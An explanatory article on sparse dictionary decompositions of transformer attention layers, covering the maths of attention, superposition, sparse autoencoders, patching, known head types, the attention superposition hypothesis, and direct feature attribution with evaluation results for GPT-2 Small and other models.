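# Sparse dictionary decompositions of transformer attention layers

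## What an attention layer computes and how a sparse dictionary describes it

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector of numbers per token, and successive layers update these vectors. Attention layers, which move information from one token to another, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each token's vector separately. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers did much of the early work, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

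Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, at first used the attention head as their unit of explanation. The head is an awkward unit because it often has several unrelated roles, some of which it shares with other heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. A sparse dictionary decomposition describes the same layer with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active on any given token. Researchers hope that each unit has one job that a person can describe.

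### One attention layer, step by step

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a mathematical description of transformers that much later work uses. It starts from the residual stream, which at each token position is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. The residual stream at position $i$, written $x_i$, is a vector with 768 entries in GPT-2 Small.

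Each head $h$ has three weight matrices, which turn $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than $x_i$ (64 entries in GPT-2 Small):

$$q_i^h = W_Q^h x_i, \qquad k_i^h = W_K^h x_i, \qquad v_i^h = W_V^h x_i.$$

The query at a destination position $i$ meets the key at every source position $j$ up to and including $i$; a mask hides later tokens. Their dot product, scaled by the square root of the head's dimension, is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

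$$A_{ij}^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

These weights form the head's attention pattern. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights,

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h,$$

so a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on one token and 0.1 on another returns nine tenths of the one's value plus one tenth of the other's.

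The layer then joins the outputs of its $H$ heads end to end into one vector $z_i = [z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H]$, the concatenated head outputs. An output projection $W_O$ maps $z_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result, the attention output, to $x_i$. Cutting $W_O$ into one block of columns per head makes the structure plainer:

$$W_O z_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_i^h.$$

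The heads therefore work independently, and their contributions add. Each head fills its own block of 64 entries in $z_i$, so we can tell which head produced which entries. We can no longer tell this from the entries after the projection, which is why some of the dictionaries decompose $z$ rather than the attention output.

### The QK and OV circuits

Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, and values only through what $W_O$ does to them. So the four matrices of a head collapse into two:

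$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^{\top} W_K^h, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h.$$

The QK circuit decides where the head attends, because the unscaled score between two positions is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^h x_j$. The OV circuit decides what the head moves once it attends there. Both matrices have a rank no higher than the head's dimension, so a GPT-2 Small head reads from and writes to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. The whole layer becomes

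$$\text{attention output at } i \;=\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j.$$

With the pattern $A$ fixed, this expression is linear in the values, and in the $x_j$ that produce them. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the pattern as running the model twice, first to record every attention pattern and then again with the recorded patterns in place of new ones. Real models also rescale the residual stream before each layer, so the analyst has to freeze that step too. Because the expression is linear, the output splits exactly into a contribution from each head and each source token. However, this method takes the pattern as given, although the pattern itself depends on the residual stream through a product and then a softmax. An attribution with frozen patterns can therefore trace what a head moved from "Mary" to the end of a sentence, but it doesn't explain why the head attended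 to "Mary".

The separation into two circuits also limits what a single head can express. Where a head attends depends on both the source and destination tokens, but its effect on the prediction depends only on the source token. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and so raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

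### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity was observed in neurons, the individual coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. An active feature then makes other features look slightly active, which is called interference. If features are sparse (each is rarely active), interference is also rare,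 and a nonlinearity can filter out much of what remains. Polysemanticity alone does not establish superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the counterexample of two features on perpendicular directions turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the features do not overlap.

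A small example of superposition stores two features in a single number. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, recovers the first feature from $h$ and the second from $-h$. It errs only when both features are active and cancel out, so it explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. A similar hypothesis about attention is that a layer carries out more elementary operations than it has heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that, in small controlled transformers, separate updates can share an attention circuit even when the factors they update occupy orthogonal subspaces.

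### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large set, it should be possible to learn the set from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let $y$ be an activation vector, for instance the concatenated head outputs at one token. An encoder computes a long list of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds $y$ from them:

$$f(y) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i f_i(y)\, d_i + b, \qquad y = \hat{y} + \varepsilon(y).$$

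Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, its input is the pre-activation, and each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than $y$ has entries. The error term $\varepsilon(y)$ is the part of $y$ that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Adding it back restores $y$ exactly, so an analyst can insert an SAE into a model without changing the model's behaviour and still measure how much of that behaviour depends on the error term.

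Without further pressure the encoder would use many features at once. The older remedy adds an L1 penalty to the squared reconstruction error, so that training minimises

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(y).$$

The penalty favors smaller activations as well as fewer of them, so the reconstruction is systematically too small. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token, which sets the sparsity directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. In all of these SAEs, some features may stop activating during training and never recover. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens.

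The word "feature" also refers to a learned direction $d_i$ together with its activation on each token. Whether these learned features match anything the network itself uses is an empirical question. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training, so, as Shi and colleagues note, a dictionary with 30 million entries would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

### Scoring a reconstruction

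Three numbers recur in the literature. L0 is the average number of features active per token; lower means sparser. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean activation. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always returning the mean. FVU weights every direction by how much it varies, and a direction that varies a great deal may have little effect on what the model predicts.

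Loss recovered measures that effect. The researcher puts the reconstruction in place of the original activation, lets the rest of the model run, and records the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The comparison point is zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. In the form that Kissane and colleagues use,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

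In a hypothetical example, if the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.5 with the layer zeroed and 3.1 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 80%. If zeroing the layer raises the loss a lot, even a mediocre reconstruction can score well, and scores that use different baselines are not comparable.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers also use ablation to find which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for this purpose, since later layers may rely on a component's average output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and turned to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant.

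Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an internal activation, then runs the model on the other prompt, substituting the saved activation for the corresponding one, and measures how far the answer shifts between Rome and Paris. This identifies only components that handle the difference between the prompts, so it leaves out a component that only registers that the input is an English sentence.

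Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component suffices to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If a later step requires both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone leaves it intact. In real models, some heads take over when another is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation therefore tends to understate how much a component normally contributes.

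Patching a component normally changes everything downstream of it. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching, which changes only what one chosen component receives from another. This distinguishes a direct connection between the two from one that runs through a third component.

### Kinds of head already known

The same 2022 work is the source of the best-known test case for new descriptions of attention. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 Small's behaviour on this task to a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence,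 where it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The circuit also contains two types of head that occur well beyond this task. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token forward. An induction head continues repeated sequences by raising the probability of [B] after [A][B] … [A]. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has marked [B] with the information that [A] came before it. The query at the second [A] matches that mark, so the head attends to [B], and its OV circuit promotes [B] as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer cannot do this because [B] and the second [A] initially have no information in common. Olsson,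 Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where the head must attend to the right position and raise the probability of the token there. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and works alongside the kind that copies token by token.

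Successor heads map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified them by their OV circuits in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Attention patterns are a less reliable way to identify them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models for heads that attend to the current token, the classic sign of a successor head. The top candidates in two of the models put at least 78% of their attention on the current token, but the top candidate in Pythia 1B put 91% on the previous token and only 7% on the current one.

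Copy suppression heads make a model less likely to repeat earlier words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. A copy suppression head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 76.9% of the effect of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) to this mechanism. The same head had already been found in the IOI circuit, where it lowered the score of the correct name.

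Attention-sink heads put most of their attention on one token, usually the first. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with no information to move still has to attend somewhere, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the first token as a place where it can do so while changing almost nothing. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a figure of almost 80% of all attention in Llama-3 405B going to such sinks. In the models trained for *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the value vector at such a sink shrank to nearly zero, so the head output almost nothing even with an attention weight close to 1. Models trained on a different task, which required them to broadcast information to every position, developed sinks whose values stayed at normal size and carried content.

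## The hypothesis that attention units are spread across heads

An attention unit is a hypothesised elementary operation that moves one kind of information between certain tokens. The attention superposition hypothesis is that a layer implements more of these units than it has heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the hypothesis into two claims, that one unit may extend over several heads and that one head may contain parts of several units. If both are true, studying heads one at a time is misleading, because any one head's behaviour mixes parts of different units.

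There is more evidence that one head can do several jobs than that one unit can extend over several heads. Many heads with several jobs are known. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The head attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model compute the width of a line. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model receives as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". But as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a unit that extends over several heads.

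Finding that a head does several jobs doesn't establish superposition. An MLP neuron writes to a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write to as many directions as it has dimensions, so it can write three unrelated results to three separate directions, and later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their line-width head works this way.

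A head becomes crowded when it has more features to represent than dimensions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tested this with a toy head of dimension 5 that had to match 5 to 10 features. When there were more than five, the extra features mostly ended up on the head's weakest direction, where the model could not distinguish them and sometimes matched a feature with the wrong partner. The features that required the highest attention scores still each had their own direction.

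### The first toy models and a correction

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. They called the units "attentional features" and described them as linear combinations of heads that attend between a pair of tokens. In their experiments, they trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A came earlier and B is the current token, predict C".

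They chose rules that share an earlier token, such as "keep … in" → "mind" and "keep … at" → "bay", because a single head mixes up their completions. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models encoded each rule in at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can implement a large number of these rules with no error. In the "keep" example, one head always attends to the current token and promotes the matching completion, such as "mind" after "in" or "bay" after "at". When "keep" is present, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel and the prediction stays uniform. In trained models, each head instead took a subset of the rules, but the team was no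 longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. The rules had outnumbered the heads only because the researchers had counted each skip-trigram as a separate unit.

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for a different reason why attention units might be spread across heads. In their task, the final token is 0, two earlier tokens come from the numbers 1 to 4, and the correct answer depends on the pair. Each of the model's two heads learned a strict ranking of the four numbers and attended only to the highest-ranked number present. The ranking, from highest to lowest, was 2, 3, 4, 1 in one head and 1, 4, 3, 2 in the other.

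Suppose the pair is 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which rules out 2 as the other number, so it promotes the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1 as the other number, so it promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets a contribution from both heads. The correct answer therefore comes from adding two ambiguous outputs, which is close to what the hypothesis describes. But a single head of dimension 4 or more can also solve this task, so a shortage of heads does not explain why the computation is split across two.

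A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* drew a general lesson from Anthropic's correction. If a model implements an algorithm in a way that doesn't line up with its heads, that doesn't mean the algorithm is approximate or that the model is packing in more circuits than would otherwise fit. The researchers may not have understood the algorithm yet.

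### Five units in two heads

A convincing toy model therefore needs a known number of units and fewer heads than units. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built one in Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*. They created five ground-truth units, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. The OV matrices were random but fixed, while the attention patterns and the residual stream were redrawn for every sample. Both the patterns and the OV matrices were highly sparse, with most entries zero. The training target was the sum of the five units' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

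The model had to reproduce this target with two heads. It received the five true patterns and learned one matrix that mixed them down to two. The same matrix mixed the five OV matrices down to two. Write $A^k$ and $W^k$ for the pattern and OV matrix of unit $k$, and $m_{hk}$ for the weight of unit $k$ in head $h$. The two heads then have

$$\tilde{A}^h = \sum_{k=1}^{5} m_{hk} A^k, \qquad \tilde{W}^h = \sum_{k=1}^{5} m_{hk} W^k.$$

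Each unit thus has a pair of weights $m_k = (m_{1k}, m_{2k})$, which is a point in a plane. Multiplying out the heads' summed output, before the ReLU, gives

$$\sum_{h} \sum_j \tilde{A}^h_{ij}\, \tilde{W}^h x_j \;=\; \sum_{k,\,l} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the five units, each scaled by the squared length of $m_k$. Every other term is interference, which combines unit $k$'s attention pattern with the information that unit $l$ moves. An interference term is zero if $m_k$ and $m_l$ are perpendicular, but at most two directions in a plane can be mutually perpendicular, so a model that keeps all five units will have some interference.

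The team's plot of the five points strongly resembled the geometric figures that features form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If the points formed a regular pentagon, one of those figures, and each $m_k$ had length 1, neighbouring units would interfere with strength $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ and the others with strength $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. Suppose one unit is active and correctly writes 1.0 to an output entry. A neighbour's OV matrix, applied to the same source token, may then wrongly write 0.31 to another entry. A non-neighbour's OV matrix may write −0.81 to a third, but the ReLU sets that to zero if nothing else contributes there.

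The team tended to see no sign of superposition when the OV matrices were dense instead of sparse. The formula suggests that this is because a dense $W^l$ spreads its errors over nearly all output entries, where they corrupt the other units' results, whereas a sparse one limits them to a few entries.

This toy model shows that training can find such an arrangement under the right conditions, but not that real layers meet those conditions. The model received the true attention patterns instead of having to compute them, and its mixed patterns could contain negative weights, which a softmax cannot produce. A real attention layer also has no ReLU directly after it, although the MLP that follows might do similar filtering.

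### A pattern that neither head has

Real heads can still subtract, because the sign can come from the OV circuit. Take three source tokens and two heads that read the same quantity from each token, with values 5, 1 and 0. Head A has the attention pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0) and head B has (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their outputs are

$$A: \; 0.5 \cdot 5 + 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 = 3, \qquad B: \; 0.5 \cdot 5 + 0 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 2.5.$$

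If both heads write to the same direction but B writes with the opposite sign, the layer adds $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ to that direction. Token 1's contributions cancel, so the result is the same as if one head had the pattern $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$, which no softmax head can have. Raising token 1's value from 5 to 500 changes the heads' outputs to 250.5 and 250, but the difference is still 0.5.

Together the heads move no information from token 1, although each head examined alone would appear to do mainly that. Ablation would also mislead, because zeroing B raises the result from 0.5 to 3 and zeroing A lowers it to −2.5. One input is not enough to identify the combined operation, since a single head that attended only to token 2 and wrote at half strength would also give 0.5. Changing the third value from 0 to 1 distinguishes them, because the pair's result falls to 0 while the single head still gives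 0.5.

Something like this subtraction occurs in trained dictionaries. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, that features with positive attention to the current token and negative attention to the previous one are common. They do not know what these features are for.

### Sightings in trained models

An early example came from a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the output of every attention layer and MLP in this model. They then split each attention feature's pre-activation into contributions from individual heads, holding attention patterns fixed.

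He and colleagues saw no significant superposition in the first of their two examples, a feature in the third attention layer that represents the state of several squares. This feature received information from the current player's moves through head 5 and from the opponent's move through head 2. For each of its three main inputs, one head accounted for between 105% and 113% of the contribution, because the other heads' small contributions were negative on balance. The second example involved three features in the first attention layer, which retrieve the pieces played in three consecutive moves. An MLP combines them to detect that a piece has been flipped. Head 7 alone produced two of these features, while heads 6 and 7 together produced the third, and He and colleagues described this as attention superposition "in the wild".

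The second example illustrates both halves of the hypothesis, since one feature draws on two heads and one of those heads contributes to all three features. But the analysis covers particular inputs and isn't claimed to hold for the model in general. Splitting a feature into contributions from each head also doesn't show whether head 6 adds something that head 7 lacks or only repeats what head 7 does.

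Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went further by splitting each weight matrix of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed on any input and the rest can be ablated in any combination. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, had substantial weight in several heads and together favored attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them, while ablating other query pieces made very little difference. This is causal evidence that several heads share one rule about where to attend.

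### Rival explanations

The most common evidence for attention superposition is a dictionary feature that several heads contribute to. He and colleagues (2025) cite such features, including the Othello one, as examples of attention superposition, but other arrangements would produce the same observation.

The heads may instead be redundant. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) summarises pruning experiments in which many heads could be removed with little loss of performance, although a few were critical. *ProxyAttn* (2025) found that on long texts, heads in the same layer (except the first layer) attend to largely the same tokens, so the scores of a few heads can approximate those of the rest. A feature that draws on five copies of one head would look distributed, but any one copy would be enough to produce it, apart from its scale. In superposition, the heads together do something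 that none does alone, as with heads A and B above. Redundancy can therefore be tested by restricting the feature to its best single head and checking whether it still attends to the right tokens. Jermyn and colleagues found that features restricted this way were less interpretable and gave worse reconstructions, which counts against pure redundancy.

Heads that attend to the same tokens may move different information from them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that what the heads attending to recent tokens read overlapped about as much as it would for random matrices, or slightly less. They take this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information, perhaps because one head could not read enough of the residual stream. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a division, since spreading a set of relations over several heads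 reduces interference when the items to be related far outnumber the model's dimensions. A large unit could therefore occupy several heads without sharing any of them with other units.

A dictionary can also make the opposite error and split one large unit into several features. Most dictionaries for attention give each feature a single output direction, but an induction head that copies any token needs many. The dictionary may therefore contain one feature for copying "you", another for copying surnames, and so on. Counting these as separate units makes the layer seem to have far more units than heads, even if each head performs one general operation. Splitting of this kind should produce groups of features that share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move. Jermyn and colleagues did find groups of induction features that combine the heads in nearly identical proportions.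 Units in superposition should instead attend under unrelated conditions and interfere with each other when they are active together.

Luger and colleagues ran a related test on individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, passing features through a head's key weights and checking which ones came out close together. For the line-width head, the features closest to one about years were all about years, which suggests that the head has a separate job involving years. For another head, which helps the model select the answer to a multiple-choice question, the "correct answer" feature came out close to features that mark relevant content in quite different settings, although these are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Their best guess is that this head has one job with many dimensions, but they examined only a handful of examples.

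Several heads may also write to the same direction independently. The first Othello feature fits this description, since head 5 supplies the player's own moves, head 2 supplies the opponent's, and each contribution makes sense without the other. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output receives only the sum, so it assigns one feature to both. Jermyn and colleagues note that the mixture of heads behind such a feature varies from prompt to prompt. If the contributions are independent, ablating one head should remove only its own part and leave the other part correct. In superposition, the heads must contribute in a particular proportion, and ablating one should expose interference that it had been cancelling. Restricting features to a single head cannot distinguish these two explanations, because it would also damage a feature with two independent contributors.

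Luger and colleagues set a demanding standard for a confirmed case. The behavior must be hard to interpret in any single head but become clear when several heads are viewed together. They would also like to find a unit hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when strongly active. The shared rule that Bushnaq and colleagues published a day later is the closest candidate, but its strongest head is easy to recognise on its own because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

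## Sparse autoencoders trained on concatenated head outputs

If attention units are spread across heads, a dictionary meant to find them should cover all the heads together. Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per layer on $z_i$, the concatenated outputs of all the layer's heads at position $i$. The SAE reconstructs $z_i$ from feature directions $d_k$ with activations $f_k(z_i)$, leaving an error term. Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 features, or 32 for every entry of $z_i$. Those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. Each dictionary took one night to train on a single A100 graphics processor. The training sequences were 128 tokens long, so the dictionaries contain nothing learned from longer contexts.

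### Why the concatenated outputs

Kissane and colleagues concatenated the heads' outputs so that the dictionary could include features that are linear combinations of several heads' outputs. A separate SAE for each head would be simpler, but it could find only features visible in that head's output. For example, the two heads in the previous section have outputs of 3 and 2.5, which partly cancel when the layer adds them with opposite signs. A dictionary for either head alone would represent a quantity that comes mostly from token 1. An encoder that reads both outputs can weight them by +1 and −1, which recovers the 0.5 that the layer writes.

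They could also have trained on the attention output $W_O z$, where they expected to find the same features because it is a linear transformation of $z$. They preferred $z$ because each direction $d_k$ then has one block of entries per head, and the norm of a block indicates how strongly that head contributes to the feature. Directions learned on $W_O z$ have no such blocks.

The choice also affects which errors training penalises. An SAE trained on $z$ minimises $\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2$, while one trained on the attention output minimises $\lVert W_O(z - \hat z) \rVert^2$. If $W_O$ shrinks some direction of $z$ almost to zero, the SAE trained on $z$ still has to reconstruct that direction, even though later layers barely receive it.

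### Splitting an activation by head and by source token

Direct feature attribution (DFA) shows which heads and source tokens activated a feature. Let $w_k$ be the row of the encoder that reads feature $k$, and cut it into one block $w_k^h$ per head. Before the nonlinearity, the feature's activation is a dot product, which splits into one term per head:

$$f_k^{\text{pre}}(z_i) = w_k \cdot z_i + b_k^{\text{enc}} = \sum_h w_k^h \cdot z_i^h + b_k^{\text{enc}}.$$

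Each $z_i^h$ is itself a weighted sum of value vectors. With the attention weights held fixed, each head's term therefore splits again by source token:

$$f_k^{\text{pre}}(z_i) = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \,\bigl(w_k^h \cdot v_j^h\bigr) + b_k^{\text{enc}}.$$

Consider a made-up layer with two heads of dimension 2 and two source tokens, "Which" and "pass". The encoder row is $(1, 2)$ for head 1 and $(1, -1)$ for head 2. Head 1 has the values $(1, 1)$ at "Which" and $(1, 0)$ at "pass", so the encoder reads $1 + 2 = 3$ from the first token and 1 from the second. Head 2 has the values $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, from which the encoder reads 2 and −1. Multiplying by the attention weights gives every contribution:

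| | "Which" | "pass" | Total by head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total by source token | 3.4 | −0.3 | 3.1 |

If the encoder bias is −1, the pre-activation is 2.1. A ReLU leaves this positive value unchanged, so the split is exact for any active feature. However, the bias belongs to no head, so a head's attribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. Removing head 1 would lower the pre-activation from 2.1 to −0.5 and switch the feature off. The activation would fall by 2.1, although DFA attributes 2.6 to head 1.

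Activations can also be split by head when the dictionary is trained on the attention output. If $u$ is one of its encoder rows, then $u \cdot W_O z$ equals the sum over heads of $u \cdot W_O^h z^h$. He et al. split their Othello features this way. Activations can therefore still be attributed to heads when the dictionary is trained after the projection, although the learned directions no longer divide into one block per head.

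### Tracing features back through earlier layers

The values come from the residual stream, which is a sum of the outputs of earlier layers, so the same linear split can continue backwards. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive DFA. Suppose feature $m$ in an earlier attention layer, with output projection $W_O'$, is active at source token $j$ with activation $f_m$. Write $N_j$ for the normalisation that the later layer applies at that token, with its scale frozen. Through head $h$, feature $m$ contributes

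$$f_m \; A_{ij}^h \; w_k^h \cdot \bigl(W_V^h\, N_j\, W_O'\, d_m\bigr)$$

to the pre-activation of feature $k$ at position $i$. Inside the brackets, the earlier layer writes the direction $d_m$ to the residual stream, and the later layer normalises it and turns it into a value. The encoder reads this value, and the attention weight scales it. In the example above, head 1's value at "Which" might be the sum of $(1, 0.5)$ from an earlier attention feature and $(0, 0.5)$ from the token's embedding. The contribution of 2.4 would then split into $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ from the feature and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ from the embedding.

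In practice the procedure has an extra step, which uses a second set of SAEs trained on the residual stream:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some destination token.
2. Use DFA to find the source tokens that contribute most to it.
3. At one of these tokens, split the residual stream into features with the residual-stream SAE, and score the contribution of each.
4. Split one of these features into contributions from the embeddings and from each earlier attention layer and MLP.
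5. Split the output of an earlier attention layer into its own SAE features, choose one, and return to step 2 with the source token as the new destination.

Kissane and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". For the most active attention feature in layer 10 at the last token, the largest contribution is 0.52 from "is", followed by 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back from "is" leads to a layer 2 feature that activates on tokens following "Dave". So information about the name seems to reach the end of the prompt in two steps, from "Dave" to "is" and from "is" to the last token.

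The same example also shows two weaknesses. At "is", the error term of the residual-stream SAE makes the largest contribution, 0.13, while the largest from any feature is 0.07. The trace then follows a residual feature whose strongest source is the MLP in layer 5, where it has to stop because an MLP is not linear. The released tool for GPT-2 Small therefore follows only paths from one attention layer to another.

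### Sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability

The evaluation covers every layer of GPT-2 Small, one layer of Google's Gemma-2B and the last layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer built for interpretability research. Two of the paper's authors judged 30 randomly chosen live features per dictionary. For each feature, they examined the 20 texts that activated it most, random examples of weaker activation, the source tokens with the highest DFA and the output tokens that the feature promotes. They counted a feature as interpretable only if it showed a clear pattern throughout.

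| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
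| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

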